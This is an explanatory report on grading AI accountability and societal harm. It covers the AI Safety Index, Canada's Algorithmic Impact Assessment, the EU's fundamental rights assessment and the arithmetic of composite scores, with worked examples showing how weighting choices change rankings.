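A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question if it explains that it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. Writer, for example, got full marks for usage data because it explained that its business customers hold key information about usage. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The rule is fair to Writer, which can't publish what it doesn't know, but someone who wants to know how many people the model affects still can't find out from its disclosures.

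Developers can also score well on disclosure with poor evidence. Reuel and colleagues checked only whether a report described an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. A developer that publishes its model's accuracy on BBQ can get a 2 for bias, even though that figure is a doubtful measure of bias. The index's method does not include checking whether a company's statements are true.

Companies can also learn to tailor their answers to the scoring. The index team supplied sample answers in 2025, and IBM copied their format in almost every reply. That made the replies easier to compare, but it also showed the other companies how to earn a point. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that extra reporting could most burden small developers and those in poorer countries.

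## Grading accountability by expert panel and questionnaire

A vendor's high disclosure score is little help to a rejected applicant if nobody has to explain the decision to her. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe accountability as a relation between an actor, such as the operator of a system, and a forum, such as auditors or the public. They break it down into 56 criteria for formal audits, arranged in a grid of data, model, code and system against development, assessment, mitigation and assurance.

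Few outsiders have the time or access for an audit like that. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. Canada's federal government has its departments fill in a questionnaire about their own systems, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. Each covers only some of the things that an evaluator could check:

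| What to check | Evidence that would count | AI Safety Index | Canada's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible person | A name, and the power to stop the system | Part of one indicator | Name of the senior official in charge of the programme |
| Records | Logs from which somebody could reconstruct a decision | No separate indicator | Audit trails |
| Outside review | A report by people the developer doesn't control | Two indicators | Consultations |
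| Incident reporting | Dated reports to an authority | One indicator | Not a listed area |
| Whistleblower protection | A policy, and the treatment of people who used it | Three indicators | Not a listed area |
| Appeal and redress | Decisions corrected and losses repaid | No separate indicator | The recourse process |

The Index focuses mainly on people who could raise an alarm inside a company, while Canada's questionnaire focuses mainly on people who receive a decision. Naming someone on a form is also weak evidence of accountability if that person has no power to act. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and it wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

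Redress is the hardest item to check. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists "harms and redress" as the last of its ten components of an impact assessment. Canadian departments first complete their questionnaire before a system goes into use, when they can describe an appeal process but can't yet report how many appeals succeed. Even that number could mislead, because it leaves out people who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them appeal and 120 win. If only 5 per cent of the 9,800 who didn't appeal were also refused wrongly, the appeals would have corrected 120 mistakes and missed 490.

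### Whistleblowers and incident reports

US states have begun to make incident reporting and whistleblower protection legal duties. The institute gave its reviewers three state laws as background: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

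SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, covering events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A biased hiring tool would not qualify, however many applicants it rejected, and a data labeller who reported such a tool would have to rely on other laws for protection. The number of reports under SB 53 would therefore be a poor measure of most of the harms in the six categories.

A company's whistleblowing policy is easier to grade than its treatment of whistleblowers. Of the 35 questions in the institute's company survey, 16 concern these policies. The institute found that Meta's policy scored reasonably well on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The number of internal reports is also ambiguous, because a company with none may have no problems or may have made its staff afraid to report them.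 It would be more informative to know how quickly managers answered each report and whether the person who made it still worked there a year later.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety means a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The grading had four stages:

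1. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, news reports and published safety benchmark results. Five of the nine companies also answered its survey.
2. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance received the evidence. They graded companies only in the domains that matched their expertise.
3. Each reviewer gave a company one letter per domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), against a fixed standard instead of ranking companies against one another.
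4. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
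| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The scores are more informative than the letters. The institute seems to round down to the nearest letter, so OpenAI got a C for 2.28 when a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising OpenAI by a full letter in one domain would have added 0.024 to its score, probably enough to keep the C+ it got in the previous edition. The 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for a small disagreement among reviewers to explain.

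Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. In the governance and accountability domain, three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and the other concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. A reviewer who cares most about structure could give a company a B where another gives it a D, even if they agree on every fact. The institute accepts this variation as a consequence of using experts' judgement, which is reasonable when nobody knows the correct weights. But it also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a domain score of 2.0 means that everybody gave a C or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. Both of the disclosure studies described earlier reported how often their scorers agreed, but outsiders cannot calculate this for the Index.

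### Public claims and the institute's position

The institute says that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also has trouble telling a company that does little from one that publishes little. DeepSeek's F in risk assessment might mean that the company does no testing or that it doesn't disclose its testing. Neither gives customers the assurance they need, but a regulator would respond differently to each.

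The grades also depend partly on what the institute wants companies to do. One indicator in the information-sharing domain covers whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another covers whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. On the Future of Life Institute's website, one of these reviewers, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

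These commitments probably affect the grades less than critics might suspect. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A on both disputed ones would gain 0.8 in that domain and 0.13 overall. Existential safety, where a panel's general outlook should matter most, is one of six domains. Without it, Anthropic would score about 2.9, OpenAI 2.4, Google DeepMind 2.2 and Meta 1.5, and their order would not change. A panel with different views might still have graded the other five domains differently, which is harder to check.

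Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers. Its customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need, and it argues that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes the developer controls how people use the model, such as the one for protection against customers who retrain it to remove its safeguards. But the objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance and accountability, because a company can release its models openly and still publish a whistleblowing policy and a safety framework.

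A bigger problem for evaluating societal harm is that the "current harms" domain is narrow. The institute acknowledges that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the scope of harm. It lists harms that extend beyond what benchmarks capture, including AI-associated psychosis and self-harm, wrongful deaths, damage to education, concentration of power and environmental costs. Reviewers can take some of these into account through a new indicator on major incidents and how companies responded. None of the 37 indicators covers electricity, water or the pay of data workers, so a company could earn an A even if its data centre depleted a town's water supply.

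### Outside evaluators and their independence

An outside evaluator who could read a company's internal records and question its staff could check claims that the institute has to take on trust. Two of the Index's indicators give companies credit for outside scrutiny, one for letting independent experts test a model before its release and the other for having them review the company's own safety evaluations.

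Outside evaluators are not always independent, so in its 2026 survey the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their relationship with each evaluator, including financial and governance ties and commercial dependence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer may hesitate to publish a result that could end the contract.

Good access is also of little use to the public if the developer controls the report. For its hiring audit, pymetrics gave up that control. Graders could check who chose the audit's scope, who pays for it, how long the company can delay publication, and whether the report marks and explains each redaction.

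### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems where an officer makes the final decision. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to publish the final results and keep them up to date.

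The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The last column below shows the risk points for a hypothetical system that recommends which disability benefit applications to refuse.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
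| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 96 |

If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50 |
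| III | High | 51–75 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100 |

Suppose the department scores 61 for mitigation. That is 79.2 per cent of the maximum, too low for a deduction, so the system's score stays at 96, or 56.8 per cent, which is Level III. With one more mitigation point, the department would reach 80.5 per cent, and the system's score would fall to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48.3 per cent, which is Level II.

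That one point matters because the level determines what the department must do. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, Levels II, III and IV all require peer review, but higher levels have stricter requirements for the kind of review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. The credit also gives a department no reason to improve from 20 mitigation points to 50, or from 62 to 77.

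A department can also get a lower impact level because it doesn't know the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can make the score too low. If the benefit team didn't know the answers to risk questions that should have added 12 points, its raw score would be 84 instead of 96. That is 49.7 per cent, or Level II, without any mitigation credit.

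Adding points across areas can also hide a severe impact. A system with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and zero everywhere else would get 52 of 169 points (31 per cent) and count as "moderate". No real system would score like that, but the example shows that the questions about data can contribute more to the level than the questions about what happens to people.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) reviewed an earlier version with the same 80 and 15 per cent rules. It says the scoring is unclear and some scores appear contradictory. It also objects that a single question covers equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A department that expects a serious loss of privacy but no effect on equality has to express both in one answer.

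### How completed assessments turn out

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance gives it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. That put it at Level I, which required no peer review, no notice to the people affected and no analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics. IRCC (2023), the immigration department, assessed another system at 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, which put it at Level II. Neither system earned the mitigation credit. The department also said it might withhold its system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system, which would make it harder for an applicant to argue that a rule was wrong. The government has changed the questionnaire over time, and its own team calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance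 on the Ground*. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared one completed assessment with what applicants wrote online in *Is This Not Enough?*. The assessed system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants. Officers make every refusal and aren't told its rules. The department rated the system Level II overall but rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive decisions.

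The assessment describes bias tests, audit trails and logs of cases in which officers overrode the system, but repeatedly notes that the documents aren't public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. An outside review by Canada's National Research Council was more informative. It identified the model as a decision tree, a series of branching rules that people can follow, and recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

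That explanation doesn't reach applicants. Das and colleagues studied 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and identified three groups of posts about these visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the total. One person described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover and was refused a transit visa, partly for insufficient funds. Others compared waiting times, which one said had risen from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances.

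These accounts can't show that the system caused a refusal or a delay, because officers made the refusals and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. They do reveal a weakness in the rating, because the assessment gives little detail on how the system's sorting affects processing times. A system that speeds up simple cases also determines who waits, and an applicant can lose a job because of the wait even if the visa is eventually granted.

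Canada's register of government AI, first published in November 2025, gives a wider view of what departments choose to record. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations in a government with more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, and 24.4 per cent of the entries didn't specify their data. Many entries described gains in speed or accuracy without mentioning possible errors, and few explained how staff learned to interpret the results or what happened when an officer disagreed with them.

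A system for "internal use" can still affect the public. One tool in the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and an officer may overlook whatever it leaves out. *Bureaucratic Silences* examines only what departments wrote, so departments may have better training and review than the entries suggest. But somebody who wants to challenge a decision has only the entries to rely on.

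Private companies have trouble with questionnaires for more practical reasons. For *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) carried out 107 assessments with teams at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight people about the process. Teams were asked whether they had measured unequal outcomes for listeners and creators, and what level of inequality they would correct. Many of their difficulties arose before they could judge harm, because they didn't know how to test for fairness, worked with ageing software, or had nobody to do the work. A team may therefore leave an answer blank because it lacks a method rather than because it is hiding something. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments didn't directly involve people who might have suffered harm.

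### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, rather than the systems' developers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants with AI would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

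The organisation must describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must then notify the national regulator of the results. Article 27 sets no points, levels or pass mark, so a department can't reach a lower level by earning one extra mitigation point, as it can in Canada. It also means that no score automatically triggers a stricter review. The assessments' effect therefore depends largely on whether regulators read them and question weak ones.

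The Act, as adopted in 2024, made this duty apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for most of the uses that Article 27 covers, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations can no longer rely on the original date for compliance.

Dutch public bodies have piloted a similar assessment, FRAIA. After the pilots, a report from the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended exploring whether to align it with Article 27 and clarifying how it relates to other assessments organisations already carry out. It also suggested that public bodies streamline the work between them, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. This would save time on the technical questions, but each municipality would still have to work out who lives there, how a wrong decision would harm them and which official would hear their complaints.

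## Combining the criteria into one score

An evaluator who has used several of these methods might have watt-hours per reply, a ratio of selection rates, a percentage of violating replies and a grade for accountability, all for the same product. A composite score combines them into one number. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its examples are indexes that rank countries, but the same arithmetic works for AI systems and developers.

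The handbook describes ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the result. Four operations within them largely decide who comes first:

1. Normalisation puts the measures on one scale.
2. Weighting sets how much each measure counts.
3. Aggregation combines them.
4. Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices, to find out whether the ranking changes.

### Scales, weights and means

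The simplest way to normalise is to replace each value with its rank, but this discards how far apart the systems are. Min-max normalisation keeps that information:

normalised score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

For energy, where less is better, the evaluator subtracts the result from 1. Three models that use 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 Wh per reply would score 1, 0.75 and 0. Adding a fourth model that uses 4.2 Wh would raise the third model's score from 0 to 0.9, although its energy use hasn't changed. The star bands of the AI Energy Score have the same weakness. Measuring each model's distance from a fixed target avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the target.

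Weights normally add up to 1. Most composite scores give every measure the same weight, but the OECD warns that this is still a choice. If an index contains two measures of fairness and one of energy, equal weights make fairness count twice as much as energy. Statistical methods don't remove the judgement either. Principal components analysis, a method for finding measures that rise and fall together, gives the most weight to those that vary most between the systems compared. A harm that every system caused to the same degree would get almost no weight, however bad it was.

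Measures have to be chosen before they can be combined, and the choice tends to favour whatever is easy to measure. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 63 publications on scoring AI against the seven requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines, and found well-developed measures for fairness but a lack of standard criteria elsewhere. A composite score built from the available measures would therefore cover fairness in much more detail than accountability.

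There are two common ways to combine the normalised scores, written here as x, with weights w:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Suppose one system scores 0.5 for both privacy and safety, and another scores 0.9 for privacy and 0.1 for safety. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but their geometric means are 0.5 and 0.3. In an arithmetic mean, a good result offsets a bad one at a fixed rate. The AI Safety Index averages its six domains this way. In a geometric mean, offsetting gets harder as the low score approaches zero, and a zero makes the whole score zero. A minimum threshold, such as "at least 0.3 in every category", prevents good results elsewhere from offsetting a score below that level.

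### Google and Meta

The disclosure scores described earlier make a good test case, because Reuel and colleagues published averages by company and category. Each launch report got 0 to 3 points in seven categories for how much detail it gave:

| Category | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 1.33 | 0.75 |
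| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average with equal weights | 1.30 | 1.18 |

These are scores for reporting, not harm, so Meta's 2.75 doesn't mean that its models had low emissions.

Google comes first when every category has a weight of one-seventh, or about 0.14. Now let environment have a weight of w, and let the other six share the rest equally. Google averages 1.32 on those six and Meta 0.92, so the totals are:

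Google = 1.13w + 1.32(1 − w)
Meta = 2.75w + 0.92(1 − w)

The two scores are equal when w is about 0.20, and Meta leads when w is higher. At 0.20, environment counts one and a half times as much as each of the other categories, which is not an extreme weighting.

Other methods change the environment weight at which Meta overtakes Google. Min-max normalisation across the 16 developers in the published chart rescales each category so that the best developer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. No developer averaged more than 0.67 for labour, so Google's 0.67 becomes 1. Google's lead grows, and environment now needs a weight of 0.36 for Meta to overtake it.

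A third method ignores the size of each lead and compares the total weight of the categories each company wins. Google wins five categories and Meta wins two. The OECD recommends methods like this one, based only on the order of the scores, when a gain in one area should not make up for a loss in another.

| Method | Google | Meta | Environment weight above which Meta leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
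| Arithmetic mean after min-max normalisation | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Categories won | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 1.19 | 0 | None, if labour has any weight |
| Minimum of 0.5 in every category | Pass | Fail | Weights make no difference |

The geometric mean gives zero to 12 of the 16 developers. OpenAI, which has no zeros, gets 0.56, while Meta gets zero because of one category, even though it scored higher than OpenAI in five of the seven. Index builders often prevent this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the ranking then depends on the number they choose. Replacing Meta's zero with 0.1 would raise its geometric mean to 0.83, ahead of OpenAI, while replacing it with 0.001 would give 0.43, still behind. A geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for a scale on which many developers score zero.

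The geometric mean gives companies a better reason to work on their weaknesses. Raising Google's score by one point in any category adds 0.14 to its arithmetic mean, so the company might as well pick the category that is cheapest to improve. Its geometric mean would rise by 0.17 if the point were added to labour, but by only 0.07 if it were added to bias.

Changing one weight at a time leaves out most of the possible combinations. The OECD describes a simulation that draws every weight at random between 0 and 1, divides the weights by their sum, and repeats this 10,000 times. With an arithmetic mean of the scores in the table, Google would come first about 73 per cent of the time. Reporting this percentage is more honest than reporting "Google 1.30, Meta 1.18", which makes the ranking look settled. On ImpactBench, some neighbouring models also swapped places when the team changed the weights.

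### Asking people for the weights

Testing random weights shows how much the choice matters, but not which weights are right. One extreme option is the "benefit of the doubt" method, which gives each competitor the weights that maximize its own score. Google and Meta would then tie for first, because Google has the best score for bias and Meta has the best score for environment.

The usual alternative is to ask experts or the public, and the handbook covers several kinds of survey for this. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the measures. The OECD considers 10 to 12 measures the most that experts can handle this way, so they could weight the seven disclosure categories but not the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Opinion polls are cheap and easy to run. In conjoint analysis, people choose between whole packages, and the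 researcher infers from their choices how much of one thing they would give up for another.

A poll that asks how worried people are about privacy and energy measures importance, but the weights in an arithmetic mean are exchange rates. With weights of 0.2 for privacy and 0.1 for energy, losing one point on privacy lowers the score as much as losing two points on energy. Someone may call privacy "twice as important" and still reject that exchange, especially if the system already protects privacy well and uses a lot of power. Conjoint analysis comes closer to measuring which exchanges people would accept.

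The method of combining answers can also change the ranking. Suppose ten experts each divide 100 points among the categories, and six give environment 10 points while four give it 40. The mean is 22, which puts Meta first if the other categories share the rest equally. The median is 10, which leaves Google first. Neither figure measures what compromise most of a divided panel would accept. The choice of respondents can matter just as much, since a survey of chatbot users would include few people who label data or live beside a data centre.

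### Labels that stop before the total

Some schemes avoid part of this problem by not giving a total score. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposed an ethics label modelled on appliance energy labels, with separate ratings for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that led the group with the engineering association VDE, contrasts this label with a yes-or-no seal. The separate ratings let a buyer see, for example, that a product is strong on privacy but weak on reliability, and decide which matters for the job.

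The ratings come from the VCIO model, named after its four levels. A value, such as transparency, divides into criteria, such as documentation of the data. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions like "Is the data's origin documented?" The observables are the possible answers, from structured datasheets with full details to no documentation.

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the VCIO model into a specification with exact scoring rules. Answers range from A (0) to G (6). The assessor averages the indicators to get a grade for each criterion, then averages the criteria to get a grade for each value, rounding each time. For example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to B. The assessor leaves out questions that don't apply and, if a product contains several datasets or models, answers for the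 worst one.

A few indicators, called "negative anchors", are minimum thresholds. If one of them gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G, whatever the other answers are. If a "positive anchor" gets an A, the criterion gets an A unless a negative anchor has failed.

This protection doesn't apply at the next level up, where every criterion counts equally and there are no anchors. The 2022 specification has five values instead of six because it moved environmental sustainability under fairness. Fairness now has three criteria: fair development, working and supply-chain conditions, and ecological sustainability. A product with an A for the first two and a G for ecology averages 2, which is a C. The label would show a respectable grade for fairness, and a buyer concerned about energy would have to check the individual criteria to find the G.

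Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, add a level of principles between values and criteria, and argue that evaluators must adapt the indicators to each use. They tried their version on a robot that looks for radiation hazards and on face-swapping software. Different indicators make sense for such different products, but a B for one then no longer means the same as a B for the other, and labels are mainly for comparing products.

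### Averaging legal duties

COMPL-AI goes further and computes an overall score. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) start from six principles in the EU's AI Act. They drop human oversight because they found nothing in it to test in a model alone, then translate the other five into technical requirements and match those with existing tests, such as BBQ for bias. Accountability was not among the six because the Act mentions it as a seventh principle without defining it. Two requirements, explainability and corrigibility (roughly, whether people can correct or reverse an outcome), have no suitable test.

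The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models that are now old, scored each result from 0 to 1 and took simple averages at every level. These are three of the results:

| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness | Society and environment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
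| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Mistral-7B's overall score of 0.72 largely obscures its 0.40 for robustness and safety, mainly because of its high scores in two other categories. All 12 models scored at least 0.99 for privacy and 0.96 for society and environment, so these categories raise every total without separating the models. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo would average 0.74 and Mistral-7B 0.55, and the gap between them would grow from 0.12 to 0.19. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that every model got full marks for protecting personal data because current benchmarks could not detect memorisation in any of them. Evaluators should treat such a result as missing data rather than a perfect score.

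Missing results can also distort the combined score. The team left out tests it could not run, in some cases because access to commercial models was limited. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 averages 0.70, but if nobody can run the third test, it averages 0.85. A developer could therefore improve its score by restricting access.

The COMPL-AI team justifies equal weights by noting that the Act never ranks one requirement above another. That is a good reason not to give privacy twice the weight of fairness, but a weak one for averaging their scores, because a company can't make up for breaking one legal duty by exceeding another. Minimum thresholds would fit a law better, but according to *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, the team proposes none. Its stated aim is to show developers where to improve, and the separate scores serve that aim better than the total.

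An earlier Stanford exercise, described in The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*, came closer to a legal test. Researchers scored ten models in twelve categories worth up to four points each, and counted only the maximum of 48 as full compliance. A model that scores 48 has no weak category for its other scores to offset, but a total of 40 could mean losing one point in each of eight categories or scoring zero in two.

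Newer indexes still use plain averages. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro scores of 49, 93 and 68, which average 70 and earn a B, or "Good", although anything under 50 is "Poor" on the same scale. A geometric mean would give 68, which is also a B, because it mainly lowers the result when a score is near zero. Only a minimum threshold would have kept a model with a "Poor" score from getting a good grade.

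### Severity times likelihood

One way to avoid arbitrary weights is to multiply the severity of each harm by its likelihood. The product is the expected harm, which allows common nuisances and rare disasters to be compared on the same scale. For example, if a fault affects 3 in every 10,000 users and costs each of them $1,000, the expected loss is 30 cents per user.

Evaluators rarely have numbers like these. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, found that risk assessments of AI still mostly use labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". Risk managers in many fields convert such labels into ratings from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, which can put harms in the wrong order. Suppose each step up means ten times the severity or ten times the likelihood:

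| Harm | Severity rating | Likelihood rating | Product of ratings | Actual expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Moderate harm | 3 | 3 | 9 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
| Common nuisance | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 |

All three have the same expected harm, but the moderate one looks almost twice as bad. If each step on the rating scales is a tenfold increase, the evaluator should add the ratings, which gives 6 for all three. If the steps are a different size, adding and multiplying may both be wrong.

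Measured values for likelihood and severity would make the arithmetic valid, but other problems would remain. Few AI measures have a proven link to harm that people suffered, and incident records don't give rates, so the likelihood is often a guess. Severity needs a common unit, which means somebody has to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. Expected harm also ignores who bears it, so a million people losing a dollar each counts the same as one family losing a million dollars.

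The AI Ethics Impact Group's risk matrix rates uses of AI by the intensity of the possible harm and how much people depend on the decision, leaving out likelihood. It sorts these uses into five classes. Class 0 needs no ethical assessment, and in class 4 nobody should use an algorithmic system at all. Someone who dislikes a music app's recommendations can switch to another app, but someone whom the state refuses a disability benefit has nowhere else to apply. Dependence is easier to judge before deployment than likelihood, but the matrix doesn't distinguish a fault that happens daily from one that may never happen.

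### One number or several

One argument for a single score is that few buyers or voters will study seven scores for each of 16 companies. According to the OECD, a composite score also makes progress easier to follow from year to year, attracts public attention and can promote accountability. A company that would ignore a table in an appendix may respond to a front-page ranking. People who receive only the separate scores will also often combine them in their heads, using weights that nobody can inspect.

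Opponents of composite scores object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook does not settle that dispute, but it warns that a composite score can hide serious failings, and that people may choose indicators and weights to support a policy they already want.

A single score can hide a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. Jenkins and Nericcio describe a hospital choosing between two AI tools that look for diabetic eye disease, with different rates of missed cases and false alarms. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, tool A misses 5 cases and raises 100 false alarms, while tool B misses 10 and raises 40. The tools tie if a missed case is as bad as 12 false alarms. A is better if a missed case is worse than that, and B is better if it is less bad. A vendor's composite score would include some such weight, chosen by someone outside the hospital. Jenkins and Nericcio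 propose a scorecard with several measures, so that the hospital can compare the tools and make that judgement itself.

A profile with minimum thresholds is better for deciding whether to allow or buy a system, because a low electricity bill then can't make up for a chatbot that leaks medical records. However, a system just below a threshold fails while a nearly identical one passes, and someone has to choose the thresholds, just as someone has to choose weights. In the Google and Meta example, Google is the only one of the 16 developers that passes with a minimum of 0.5 in every category, and none passes with a minimum of 1.

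Each added threshold also makes it more likely that an acceptable system will be rejected by mistake. Suppose an acceptable system has a 10 per cent chance of failing any one test through measurement error. With ten independent tests, 65 per cent of acceptable systems would fail at least one. Evaluators can reduce these errors by setting thresholds only for the few harms that nothing should offset, and by repeating a test when the result is close to the threshold.

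A score can still help readers choose among the systems that pass, if they can see the separate results that make it up. A public website could list those results and let readers set the weights. In the disclosure scores, raising the weight on environment to 0.25 would move Meta into first place, but readers would also see Meta's zero for labour.
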